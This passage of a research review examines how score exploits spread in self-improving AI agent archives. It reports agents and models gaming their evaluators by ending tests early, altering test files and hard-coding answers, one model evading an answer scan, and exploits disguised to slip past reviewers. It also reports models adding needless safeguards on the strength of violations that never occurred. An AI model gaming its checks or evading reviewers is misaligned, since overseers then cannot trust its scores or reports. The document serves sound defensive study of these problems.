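To find out how an exploit affects a search, researchers need to compare runs with and without it. A few recent experiments come close by changing one part of the process, such as the filter on new programs, the rule for choosing parents or the components inside an agent, and keeping the rest the same.

### Vesper with and without its filter

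*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of a search system called Vesper on a standard geometry problem. The task is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each condition had two runs, each with a budget of 40 million tokens.

In every Vesper cycle, a coding agent edits and tests a copy of a parent program, and the evaluator scores the result. When the filter is on, a second agent reads the new code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that this reviewer flags never become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues switched the filter on and off, and did the same with the agents' access to a database of past trials. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, which did all the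 reviewing.

| Model | Filter | Past trials | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | On | Hidden | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Off | Hidden | 452 | No review | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | On | Visible | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | Off | Visible | 742 | No review | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | On | Hidden | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| Weaker | Off | Hidden | 110 | No review | 2.63586 |
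| Weaker | On | Visible | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| Weaker | Off | Visible | 90 | No review | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit could take over parent selection, and Vesper's settings make this plausible. Each of its five islands holds at most five programs, and 70% of parents come from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program. Without the filter, the stronger model's highest scores exceeded 10¹⁰, although no total above 2.88 is geometrically possible. A program with such a score should have been the parent in about 70% of draws on its island. Vesper also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands every 50 programs.

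When past trials were hidden, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the filter, and the unfiltered runs did better when past trials were visible. The valid scores in Ishibashi and colleagues' table therefore do not support their claim that the filter improved the stronger model's results. They acknowledge that the filter lowered the weaker model's scores and attribute this to reviewing, which uses tokens that could have gone toward new programs. With the stronger model, filtered runs produced about a quarter fewer programs.

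This does not show that exploits are harmless, because scores on this problem have a ceiling. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives 2.635983 as the best known value and notes that evaluators differ in how much overlap they tolerate. A tolerance of one millionth would be enough to explain why Vesper's best scores are slightly higher. The stronger model passed the best human result, 2.634, after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of its budget, so exploits could have wasted much of the rest without lowering the final score. Each reported score is also the better of two runs, so one spoiled run would not show in the results. A better test would compare how quickly runs improve on a problem with more room for improvement.

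It is also unclear how the unfiltered search kept producing valid programs. These programs may have reached the ceiling before any exploit appeared, or agents given an exploit as the parent program may have replaced it with valid code. Vesper's database records each program's lineage, but Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many descendants the exploits had.

### Access to the evaluator and to past trials

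Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The finding of zero exploits for the weaker model is fairly convincing even though the same model did the reviewing, because its unfiltered runs contained no impossible scores either. But capability is only part of the explanation. The stronger model produced about 1,500 programs per run in OpenEvolve, and none scored above 2.55. In OpenEvolve, the model writes a program in reply to a single prompt, whereas Vesper's agents can read and run the evaluation code. The systems differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the evaluation code, but it is consistent with DGM's side experiment, in which exploits were more common when agents could see the checking functions.

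*Harmony Harness* describes a cruder test of access, using agents that evolve to handle security tasks. The researchers removed the container that isolated each evaluation and the step that restored protected files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the reported scores were then 100% on every measure.

Letting agents read past trials raised the share of Vesper's programs that the reviewer flagged from 7.8% to 16.6%. This could mean that exploits spread between lineages. The database contains code changes, scores and ideas from all the islands, so an agent could copy an exploit from a program that is not its ancestor.

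Other details make transfer less likely. According to Ishibashi and colleagues, Vesper adds a program to the database only after it passes review, so agents could have copied only exploits that the reviewer missed. No program that passed review in those runs scored above 2.63110, so no missed exploit can have looked especially successful. Agents with access to past trials also used fewer tokens per program, about 70,000 compared with 119,000, and may have taken more shortcuts for that reason. Or they may have seen that scores had stopped rising and looked for another way to raise them. With two runs per condition, some of the difference could be chance. Detecting transfer would require checking which records each agent read before it wrote an exploit.

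### The parents with the most room to improve

A filter decides which programs may become parents, and the selection rule chooses among them, usually by favouring high scores. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues tested whether such rules pick the agents most worth modifying. They used tasks from τ³-Banking, where an agent handles requests from a bank's customers, and Terminal-Bench 2, where it does programming and other computer work through a command line. The starting agents were MiniSWE, whose source code can evolve, and OpenAI's Codex, where only the prompts, skills and surrounding code can evolve.

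For each combination of tasks and starting agent, Wang and colleagues took the final agent from each of four evolution methods as a candidate parent. Each parent produced three children through the same editing process. Wang and colleagues defined the best parent as the one whose children improved on it most, measured on tasks not used for selection or editing. They then calculated how often three existing selection rules, including the hyperagents rule, would have chosen that parent.

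A random draw would choose the parent that improved most 25% of the time. On banking tasks, the selection rules chose it less often, averaging 17.5% for MiniSWE and 8.8% for Codex. On terminal tasks, they chose it much more often, averaging 59.5% for MiniSWE and 55.7% for Codex. The parent with the highest test score did not improve most in any of the four groups.

These percentages are less precise than they look, since each comes from a single group of four parents. The measure is also biased towards parents that scored low by chance in their own test, because a low starting score makes their children's improvement look larger. Even the most improvable parent can be a poor choice. In the banking group with MiniSWE, its children scored 2.0 points below it on average, and the other parents' children declined even more.

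*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that designs training algorithms for language models. The system kept three parents per round, and in 11 of 21 rounds the parent that led to the best descendant did not have the highest score. Choosing a parent at random would have missed the best one in about 14 rounds, so the scores were at most slightly informative. The paper describes this evidence as retrospective, not a controlled comparison.

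A component that raises its host's score can therefore give the host more children without making the host a better starting point. However, these experiments rank whole agents and do not identify any component that has this effect.

Wang and colleagues also replayed the decision about which agents to keep, applying each method's original rule and a stricter one to 16 groups of four agents. Under the stricter rule, a new agent had to raise the average score without losing much on any substantial part of the tasks. The original rules kept the best agent in 15 groups, while the stricter rule kept it in 6. Because the stricter rule also kept fewer agents overall, a random pick from those it kept would still have been the best agent about 28% of the time, compared with 30% under the original rules. An exploit that raises scores on every part of the tasks would easily pass a rule like this.

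### Useful components that do less together

To see what individual components contribute, Wang and colleagues identified two components in each of eight evolved agents and added them one at a time to the starting agent. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and its score is the average success rate.

One agent came from the hyperagents method, using MiniSWE on banking tasks. Its first component let the agent call the bank's tools directly instead of typing shell commands. The second gave instructions for serving customers, such as to take one action at a time and base advice on documented policy.

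| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 27.4% |
| With direct tool calls only | 34.4% |
| With service instructions only | 32.0% |
| Complete evolved agent | 32.6% |

The tool calls alone added 7.0 points and the instructions alone added 4.6, a sum of 11.6, but the complete agent gained only 5.2. Wang and colleagues estimate the shortfall at 6.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 11.7.

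The result shows interference between two useful parts, similar to epistasis in genetics, where the effect of one gene depends on another. The instructions helped the starting agent, so they add capability in some hosts, but the complete agent scores 1.8 points higher without them. Testing only the complete agent could therefore make them look like a selfish component. Nothing in the experiment suggests that either component gained copies except by being useful.

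The interference may be mostly overlap. If the instructions prevented only failures that the tool calls also prevented, the complete agent would score 34.4% and the shortfall would be 4.6 points, well within the confidence interval. The remaining 1.8 points could be a real conflict or chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the starting agent lacked the direct tools, and Wang and colleagues had to rewrite the instructions for the command line before testing them alone.

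The hyperagents version of Codex showed almost the same shortfall on banking tasks, 6.6 points, but two agents from another method showed no clear interaction. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which introduced that method, had earlier found interference on Terminal-Bench 2. It tested an evolved memory, set of tools, middleware and system prompt by adding each one separately to a simple agent. Three of the four raised the score, and their gains added up to more than the complete agent's gain.

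Components can also look worse alone than they do together. In the hyperagents version of Codex on terminal tasks, the starting agent scored 69.9%. New instructions alone lowered the score to 69.1%, and new setup code alone lowered it to 68.0%, but the complete agent scored 72.6%. Some of that gain may come from other changes in the complete agent. Still, if the components had been tested only by adding them one at a time, both would have seemed useless. To identify a component that contributes nothing, researchers would have to remove it from agents that have it and add it to agents that lack it.

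### A safeguard against a failure that never happened

Components can also accumulate without being useful in any combination. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards for the agent that had played it. One safeguard blocked violations of an unspecified "special rule". In the main tests every recorded move was legal, so the right choice was to leave this safeguard off.

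The models switched the safeguard on in all 60 runs where the records contained real violations, and in none where the moves were legal and unremarkable. But when the legal moves included a harmless pattern, repeated moves to the same square, the models switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not happened. Three other patterns, which resembled no familiar board-game rule, had no such effect in 180 runs, so the models had apparently applied a rule from other games. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases.

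The safeguard did not exploit the evaluator, because the score was already perfect. In a further test, the models worked in a loop that could add safeguards but never remove them. The loop checked only whether failures had stopped, so a needless safeguard passed the check and stayed. Telling the models that the rules were complete was enough to stop them from adding needless safeguards in single proposals.

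Suppose each edit has a 2% chance of adding a needless safeguard and no edit removes one. After 50 edits, a lineage has a 64% chance of containing it. The safeguard would then be in most lineages of a large archive, even though it had never increased its hosts' number of children or moved between lineages. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a useless component can persist, but it concerns how such a component arises and stays in a single agent, not competition between agents.

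### DGM without its archive

Experiments on whole agents can show whether an archive's gains are real, even if they cannot show which components produced them. Zhang and colleagues tested DGM by changing one part of its process at a time.

| Version | How it makes the next agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Draws a parent from the archive, which edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
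| Greedy selection | Always uses the highest scorer as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive ended close to the initial agent's scores of 20% and 14%. It could not return to an earlier agent after a bad edit. Greedy selection could return to the best agent so far, but it would have abandoned the line that led to DGM's best agent, because that line's agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

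This pattern fits real improvement better than a spreading exploit. Greedy selection would concentrate on an exploit as soon as it produced the highest score, so if the gains came mainly from exploits, greedy selection should have done about as well as the full system. This argument is only suggestive, because an exploit might also take several steps to develop. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system's lead over greedy selection on Polyglot is several times that standard deviation, but nobody knows how much the greedy version's score would vary between runs.

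The best SWE-bench agent's success on Polyglot is stronger evidence of real improvement. That agent also kept some of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with o3-mini, solving 33.0% of SWE-bench tasks compared with 23.0% for the initial agent. They also evolved agents only on Polyglot's Python tasks, and the resulting agent did about as well on other programming languages as one evolved on all the languages.

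The best Polyglot agent transferred less well between models. It had evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, and with that model it solved about twice as many as the initial agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it solved 33.3% of tasks against the initial agent's 32.0%, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 36.8% against 35.6%. Polyglot has 225 tasks, so each of these gains is about three tasks. Zhang and colleagues interpret them as evidence of general improvement, but most of the Polyglot gain seems to have depended on o3-mini. The changes may have corrected weaknesses that the Claude models did not have, which would still be a real but narrower gain in capability.

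Much of DGM's improvement was therefore real, especially on SWE-bench, but its best agents may still have included useless components. A transfer test scores the whole agent, so an agent with a useless component can still do well on a new benchmark.

### Counting copies against contributions

Showing that a component promotes itself would require counting its copies, measuring what it contributes to its hosts, and finding more copies than its contribution and ordinary hitchhiking can explain. None of these experiments did this. Ishibashi and colleagues counted exploits without tracing their descent, and the DGM experiments compared only the scores of whole agents. Liu and colleagues switched transfer between lineages on and off in the Mendel Gödel Machine, but compared scores and did not count how often any component moved.

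The study that comes closest to tracking inheritance is observational. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to search released runs for edits that broke rules about running, scoring or recording agents, and found that such edits often persisted in the best agent's lineage. The paper counts an edit as tampering whether or not it benefits the agent, so these edits may have persisted by hitchhiking alongside useful ones.

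*Beneath the Surface* has more of the necessary data than the other experiments. It measures the contributions of 16 components in eight evolved agents and publishes the family tree of every run, with the starting agent and 20 attempted successors in each. It does not report which of the other agents in a tree had the same components. Someone with access to the archived code could identify those agents, then check whether agents with a component had more children than equally capable agents without it.

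## Engineering counterparts of genetic suppression

A driver makes the animal carrying it leave fewer offspring, so genes on other chromosomes gain by suppressing it. An exploit that inflates an agent's score instead gives the agent more children, and in a clonal archive those children inherit the rest of the agent's code along with the exploit. In the earlier example of ten equally capable agents, inflating one agent's score from 0.40 to 0.60 raised its share of draws from 10% to 23%. A component that disabled the exploit would cut its host's share back to 10%. Selection therefore works against such a component and favours any that protect or strengthen the exploit, just as it favours enhancers tightly linked to a driver.

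Mixing components between lineages would not change this on its own. Even a component that moves freely does better in a high-scoring host, so it gains nothing by disabling whatever raises the score. Selection favors internal suppression only if the unwanted component harms its host. A component that spreads by transfer while lowering its host's score does this, but a score exploit does not. Designers can make exploits harmful to the host, for example by excluding agents caught using them. They can also reward components separately, as the Hayek machine did by giving each small program its own account. Otherwise, they have to suppress exploits from outside the agent.

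Seven features of genomes suggest ways to do this, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Genetic mechanism | Software counterpart | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fair meiosis | Scoring and parent selection outside inherited code | Several systems use it, with few comparisons |
| Scrambling by crossing over | Fresh or held-out tasks | Tests of how well they detect exploits |
| Suppressors on other chromosomes | Independent reviewers | Tests of detection and of blocking exploits |
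| Small-RNA silencing | A library of known exploits | Practical use, with one recorded evasion |
| Recombination | Testing components in many agents | Tests on useful components, not on exploits |
| One-parent inheritance and bottlenecks | Less sharing; rebuilding from an audited base | Tests of sharing between coding agents; rebuilding is only an analogy |
| Copy-number control | Limits on size and duplication | Practical advice; as a defence against exploits, only an analogy |

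### Scoring outside the agent's code

Meiosis usually gives both alleles of a gene an equal chance, and most genes cannot change those odds. DGM similarly protects its selection process by keeping the archive rules and parent selection out of the agents' code. Because this also prevents agents from improving the rules, Zhang and colleagues consider it a limitation and leave editable rules to future work.

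To protect the score, the system lets the agent finish its work in one environment and then copies only the result, such as a code change, into a clean one. Code that no agent can edit supplies the tests, calculates the score and records it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step in training a coding model. The developers also deleted later versions of each project from its history, because they could contain the reference solution. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can improve an agent's scaffold. In each test run, the agent receives a read-only copy of its code, a task without the answer and an empty workspace.

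*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* shows what can happen without this separation. Hu and colleagues trained four small language models to write programs, using an evaluator that loaded the submitted files into the test program itself. A submission could stop the tests early with a success signal, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or add a settings file that turned failures into passes. When the prompt described these tricks, all four models' pass rates rose during training, but almost none of their programs passed a stricter evaluator that ran each solution in a separate process and compared the outputs itself. This stricter evaluator blocked all three tricks but not hard-coded answers, which accounted for most of two models' passes under it in a second experiment.

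Sometimes the agent has to edit the program that the evaluator runs. In *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025), language models tried to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed level of error on unseen text. A program could cheat by using easier text or by changing the formula for the error. The evaluator therefore overwrites the program's choices of training data, validation data and validation sequence length at run time. It also substitutes its own error formula and prevents changes to the rules about which words the model can see. With these protections, the search cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

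Jin and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the formula rules out real innovations in that part of the program. They do not report how many exploits the protections stopped. Overwriting protects only the parameters that someone thought to list.

Restricting edits to marked passages protects everything outside them. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three program-search systems to ten problems in computer systems research. They observed more and subtler exploits when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could change only selected passages. In one task, a rewritten program deleted the variable that held a memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without the limit. In the CloudCast task, a rewritten program cut its costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data it was meant to send.

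Cheng and colleagues give no rates, so it is unclear how much restricting edits to marked passages helps. The restriction also narrows the search, so they recommend starting with restricted edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Their argument assumes that code outside the marked passages cannot change. In the cache searches, however, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* found that OpenEvolve applied an edit to code that the researchers had marked as off limits. The system therefore has to check every edit against the boundary, because a comment in the code does not enforce it.

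Keeping the scoring code separate also fails if the score depends on evidence that the agent's own code produces. Node 114, for example, removed the markers of tool use that its score depended on.

### Fresh and held-out tasks

New tasks can separate hard-coded answers from the tests they fit, just as crossing over can separate a sperm-killing gene from the insensitive target that protects it. Suppose a component stores the answers to 60 tasks, and its host can otherwise solve 40% of tasks. The host scores 100% if it is tested on those 60. If the system instead draws 60 tasks at random from a pool of 600 that includes them, the component will have answers to about six, and the expected score is 46%. On entirely new tasks, the stored answers don't help, and the expected score is 40%.

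*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides each set of tasks into three parts. The model that edits the agents is given results from only one part. Results on another part decide which agents become parents, and the last part is not used in the search. Huang and colleagues used 160 tasks to guide improvement and 448 others for the final test. The best model raised the agent's score on the unseen tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, so most of that gain cannot have come from memorising the tasks that guided it.

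Variety in the test conditions matters as well as secrecy. In one problem that Cheng and colleagues studied, programs evolved to schedule work on cheap cloud computers that are not always available. Programs that evolved on one pattern of availability did worse on new patterns, but evolving them on a wider range of patterns reduced this weakness.

Fresh tasks make scores harder to compare, because one agent may draw easier tasks than another. Testing every archived agent on each new set would solve this, but with 80 agents and 60 tasks, each set would take 4,800 attempts. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) has a similar problem when it replaces one of its reviewers, because the old reviewer's scores no longer apply. It deletes those scores and rates an old agent again only if the search returns to it. An archive could do the same after changing its tasks, but it would have to run the agents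 again, whereas RQGM can give its agents' saved work to the new reviewer.

New tasks do not help against an exploit that works on any task. The cache programs kept the full memory whatever the question was, and a program that stops the tests early can do so for every problem. Similarly, crossing over does not help against a driver whose poison and antidote come from a single gene.

### Reviewers that do not profit from the score

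A suppressor on another chromosome does not share the driver's transmission advantage. Likewise, a reviewer should have no stake in the scores of the agents it reviews, and agents in those lineages should not be able to edit the reviewer. After the evaluator scores a new agent, the reviewer reads the agent's code and decides whether the agent does the intended task. The system keeps rejected agents out of the pool of parents, as Vesper's filter does.

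Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared language-model reviewers with two other ways of detecting exploits. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the test script and most of the test cases, and could edit everything in it. To detect exploits, they held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, checked whether the agent had changed the test files, and asked language models to judge its final solution. People then reviewed the solutions that any of these methods had flagged.

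Nine problems had faulty or arbitrary tests, which made it debatable what counted as an exploit. The table covers the other 145. A "shortcut" here is a solution that fits many of the tests without solving the general problem, for example by always returning zero for large inputs.

| Method | What it found | False alarms | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 2 exploits and 3 shortcuts | 4 honest solutions that were too slow or overlooked a special case | 3 shortcuts that passed every test, and 2 exploits that failed even the visible tests |
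| File-edit detection | 1 altered test script | 5 deletions of the script after the agent had solved the problem | All the hard-coded answers |
| GPT-5 as judge (two of the three agents) | All the known exploits | 1 honest solution | None known |

The judge did best, and Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to it. But there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems, and people could not read every unflagged solution, so the judge may have missed some. It also read only the final solution, so it could not have detected an altered test script. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite work in which judges did considerably worse on real software projects. A judge also costs more to run than held-out tests, and text in the agent's code could mislead it.

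A reviewer can stop an exploit from spreading without catching every copy. Hu and colleagues modelled a chain of coding agents in which each agent sees several programs that the one before it wrote. While exploits are rare, their share of the passing programs grows by a factor R at each step. A reviewer changes this factor to

R × (share of exploits accepted) / (share of other passing programs accepted).

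For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the estimated R was 3.4 when the examples included comments justifying the exploit. To stop the growth, a reviewer would have to accept exploits less than 29% as often as other programs. This threshold is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 69%.

In the experiments, every reviewer reduced the number of exploits that got through, and several stopped nearly all of them. The strictest also rejected some genuine solutions. Telling reviewers that a program had passed its tests made most of them accept more exploits, so an archive should probably hide the score from its reviewer.

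RQGM's reviewers are less independent because they evolve in the same archive as the agents whose work they judge. Each member of the archive contains both a coder and a reviewer. In a run on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts used by both. In genetic terms, the coder and reviewer are closely linked, so a change that made a reviewer lenient towards its own lineage could help that lineage spread.

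The rule for replacing reviewers limits this danger. A new reviewer takes over only if it does better than the current one on a fixed set of examples, such as code changes that people had accepted or rejected. The best coder from this system solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a search without the reviewer. This is good evidence that the linked reviewer helped, though mild favouritism could still have gone unnoticed.

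### A library of known exploits

Animals silence transposons with small RNAs that they make from fragments of earlier invaders. In the software counterpart, someone who finds an exploit saves its code, writes a check that detects it, and runs the check on every new agent. They also run it on the whole archive, since other agents may already have the exploit.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a library of this kind for a system that creates practice tasks for computer-using agents. One model prepares each task and another writes the code that scores it. In early versions, the second model could read the first one's setup files. It sometimes wrote scoring code that reported success without checking anything, or that rewarded a file for existing without checking its contents. The developers hid the setup files and added a scan for these patterns. If the scan finds a match, it returns the pattern's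 name, and the model has to rewrite the code. This feedback helps the model correct its mistake, but it could also teach a model what the scan does not detect.

A check on behaviour usually covers more cases than a search for particular text. For example, the length check that Poudel and colleagues added after the cache exploit does not depend on how a program's code is written. Cheng and colleagues made a similar change after a program for balancing work between a language model's "experts", which are parts of the model, gave no weight to 97% of them. The evaluator now requires at least one copy of each expert.

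The library can also hold reviewers' past mistakes. When RQGM replaces a reviewer, it can save the work that the old one accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting it. In a paper-writing task, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with papers by people and by AI. But the method treats everything the old reviewer accepted as a mistake, so it could also teach later reviewers to reject good work.

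A library cannot protect against an exploit the first time it appears, and a text search may not recognise a modified version. Huang and colleagues scanned web pages and other material that reached their agents for signs of benchmark answers. One of the nine models they tested, MiniMax M3, evaded the scan. They discovered this only because they also had an AI reviewer examine the complete record of every run. They then set the affected scores to zero. Such a full review requires much more reading than a pattern search.

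### Testing a component in many agents

Recombination puts a gene into many different genetic backgrounds, so its success depends on its own average effect. This does not happen in a clonal archive. If a search tool and a set of notes arose in the same lineage, every later agent might have both or neither, and comparing the agents' scores could not separate the tool's effect from that of the notes.

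Designers can build the missing combinations by taking agents from several lineages, adding the component where it is absent and removing it where it is present. They then run both versions of each agent on new tasks. The figures in this invented example are average success rates over several such agents.

| | Without the notes | With the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Without the search tool | 38% | 40% |
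| With the search tool | 49% | 50% |

The search tool adds 11 points without the notes and 10 with them, an average of 10.5. The notes add 2 points without the tool and 1 with it, an average of 1.5. These averages add up to the 12-point difference between agents with both components and agents with neither. Comparing only the original agents would have credited each component with all 12 points.

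To find an exploit, designers would need to run the comparison on both the archive's own tests and fresh tasks with protected scoring. An exploit should raise scores a lot on the archive's tests but little or not at all on the fresh tasks. If designers used only the archive's tests, the exploit would look like a valuable improvement.

Poudel and colleagues used such swaps to find out why their best cache policy worked. Replacing an early scoring formula with the final one added 67.2 points. Choosing tokens in blocks, which they had copied from an existing method, changed the result by only about 0.1. The winning program had both features, so without the test they might have seemed equally important. *Beneath the Surface* used similar tests on the components of evolved agents, but neither study looked for exploits.

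Small effects take many attempts to measure. If agents succeed on about 45% of independent attempts, each version needs about 180 attempts before a 10.5-point effect is twice its standard error. A 1.5-point effect needs about 8,800 attempts per version. The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so a full test of ten components would need 1,024 versions. Giving each test agent a random selection of components would reduce the number of versions, but it would leave more uncertainty about which components depend on each other.

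### Less sharing and smaller starting points

One-parent inheritance keeps a selfish mitochondrion in its own lineage, and bottlenecks help selection remove it. In an archive of agents, the counterpart of one-parent inheritance would be for each child to take code from one parent and read only its own lineage's notes.

Harm is easier to detect when each lineage keeps its own notes, because a bad entry then puts only that lineage at a disadvantage. If every agent reads the same library, a bad entry may lower all their scores equally, leaving no difference in scores for selection to act on.

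Hu and colleagues showed that sharing can easily spread an exploit. They trained a small model to use the settings-file trick, then gave other models some of its passing programs as examples for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 51.5% of its submissions when given three examples and in 84.9% when given ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 69.1% to 76.5% with the same increase in examples, while GPT-5.5's stayed below 1%. Limiting the number of examples would therefore help much more with some models than with others.

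Exploits also spread, though less often, through a shared memory that recorded both agents' programs and test results. In that setup, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 28.7% of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14.0%.

Adding known good solutions may be a less drastic remedy than ending all sharing. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, a different exploit became much more common between the second and third steps and stayed common. Hu and colleagues then diluted the exploit, without needing to identify it, by mixing correct solutions into the programs that could serve as examples. When the added solutions made up about 69% of the candidates, measured before testing removed the failures, all three repeats of the chain stopped passing on the exploit by the third step.

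Isolation also stops useful tools from spreading, as Weng and colleagues found when they compared archives with and without sharing. It does not stop a score exploit from spreading within its own lineage.

Designers could imitate the single-cell bottleneck more closely by periodically restarting the archive from a small agent whose code people have read in full. They would then add back only components that help on fresh tasks. This should remove most hitchhikers, but it could also discard components that help only in combination. So far the proposal rests on the analogy with bottlenecks, and its effect on exploits in an agent archive is unknown.

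### Limits on size and duplication

A selfish element with many copies in a genome is hard to remove, because disabling one copy leaves the others. The same would be true of code. Suppose an edit has a 20% chance of deleting each copy of a component. A single copy survives 80% of the time. If there are three copies, and the edit deletes each one independently of the others, at least one survives 99.2% of the time.

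A system could reject or penalise children that exceed a line limit, merge passages that do the same thing, and cap the number of lines that one edit may change. Cheng and colleagues recommend a penalty on length to discourage hard-coded answers, and suggest limiting changed lines to keep children closer to their parents. In a task of repairing faulty network measurements, they found that shorter programs coped better with noisy data. But they were comparing different search systems, so length may not have been the reason.

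They also note that length does not reliably predict quality. With one search system, the model that wrote longer programs did better on all the problems that required three or more techniques. A strict length limit could therefore prevent useful complexity.

The case for size limits as a defence against exploits still rests on analogy, and some exploits would easily pass them. The cache exploit made its program shorter by deleting a few characters, and Tierra's parasites spread because they had less code to copy. Size limits are better suited to removing duplicated or useless code.

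### Mixing that exposes parts can also spread them

Testing a component in many agents requires mixing the lineages that one-parent inheritance and bottlenecks keep apart. If the test agents can become parents, the test also transfers the component into new lineages. In the earlier example, a component that reduced its host's number of children by 10% and survived 95% of edits needed 0.145 transfers per child of an ordinary agent to spread. Suppose the system copies this component into one new host as an experiment for every five children an ordinary agent adds, and keeps that host in the archive. The transfer rate is then 0.2, so a component that would have died out becomes more common.

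Genomes cannot avoid this problem because the offspring that reveal a gene's effect also carry the gene forward. In software, designers can create test agents, record their scores and delete them. Only the scores enter the archive, and designers can use them to decide which components to copy or remove. The tests still require as much computation, but they don't spread harmful components to new hosts.

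### Exploits that a filter misses

A filter changes which exploits succeed. Suppose two exploits both survive every edit. Exploit A doubles its host's number of children, but the reviewer catches 80% of its carriers. Exploit B increases the number of children by half, and the reviewer catches 30% of its carriers. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of honest agents. Relative to honest agents, the number of A's carriers is multiplied each generation by 2 × 0.2 / 0.9, or 0.44, and the number of B's carriers by 1.5 × 0.7 / 0.9, or 1.17. If A and B start equally common, B is more than 100 times as common as A after five generations.

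The filter has stopped the stronger exploit but let the better-hidden one, B, spread. At first it catches 55% of the agents with either exploit, but this share falls towards 30% as B takes over. A drop in rejections could therefore mean either that agents have become more honest or that their exploits have become harder to detect.

In Harris's model, selection favours deception whenever deceiving an evaluator makes a program more successful. This applies to a reviewer that decides which agents may reproduce. Trained evaluators are especially vulnerable if the search directly maximises their scores. A search could find ways to fool even the more robust judge that replaced the classifier in *AI Finds A Way*.

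Exploits can also become harder to recognise as agents copy them. In the Gemini chain, early versions ended the tests with an obvious command. Later agents placed the command inside ordinary-looking code and added comments that justified it. After six steps, the new version also spread more easily to other models. Given five examples of it, Qwen3-235B used the exploit in 66.9% of its submissions, compared with 12.1% when the examples came from the original source. That chain had no reviewer, but if another programmer finds the code convincing enough to copy, more reviewers would probably accept it too.

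Designers can keep some checks out of selection altogether. They could use a second reviewer or a reserved set of tasks to test a random sample of archived agents and estimate how many exploits get past the filter, without letting the results affect which agents become parents. Selection would then not favour exploits for evading these checks. If designers start rejecting agents based on the results, selection will begin to favour whatever the checks miss, and the designers will need new checks.
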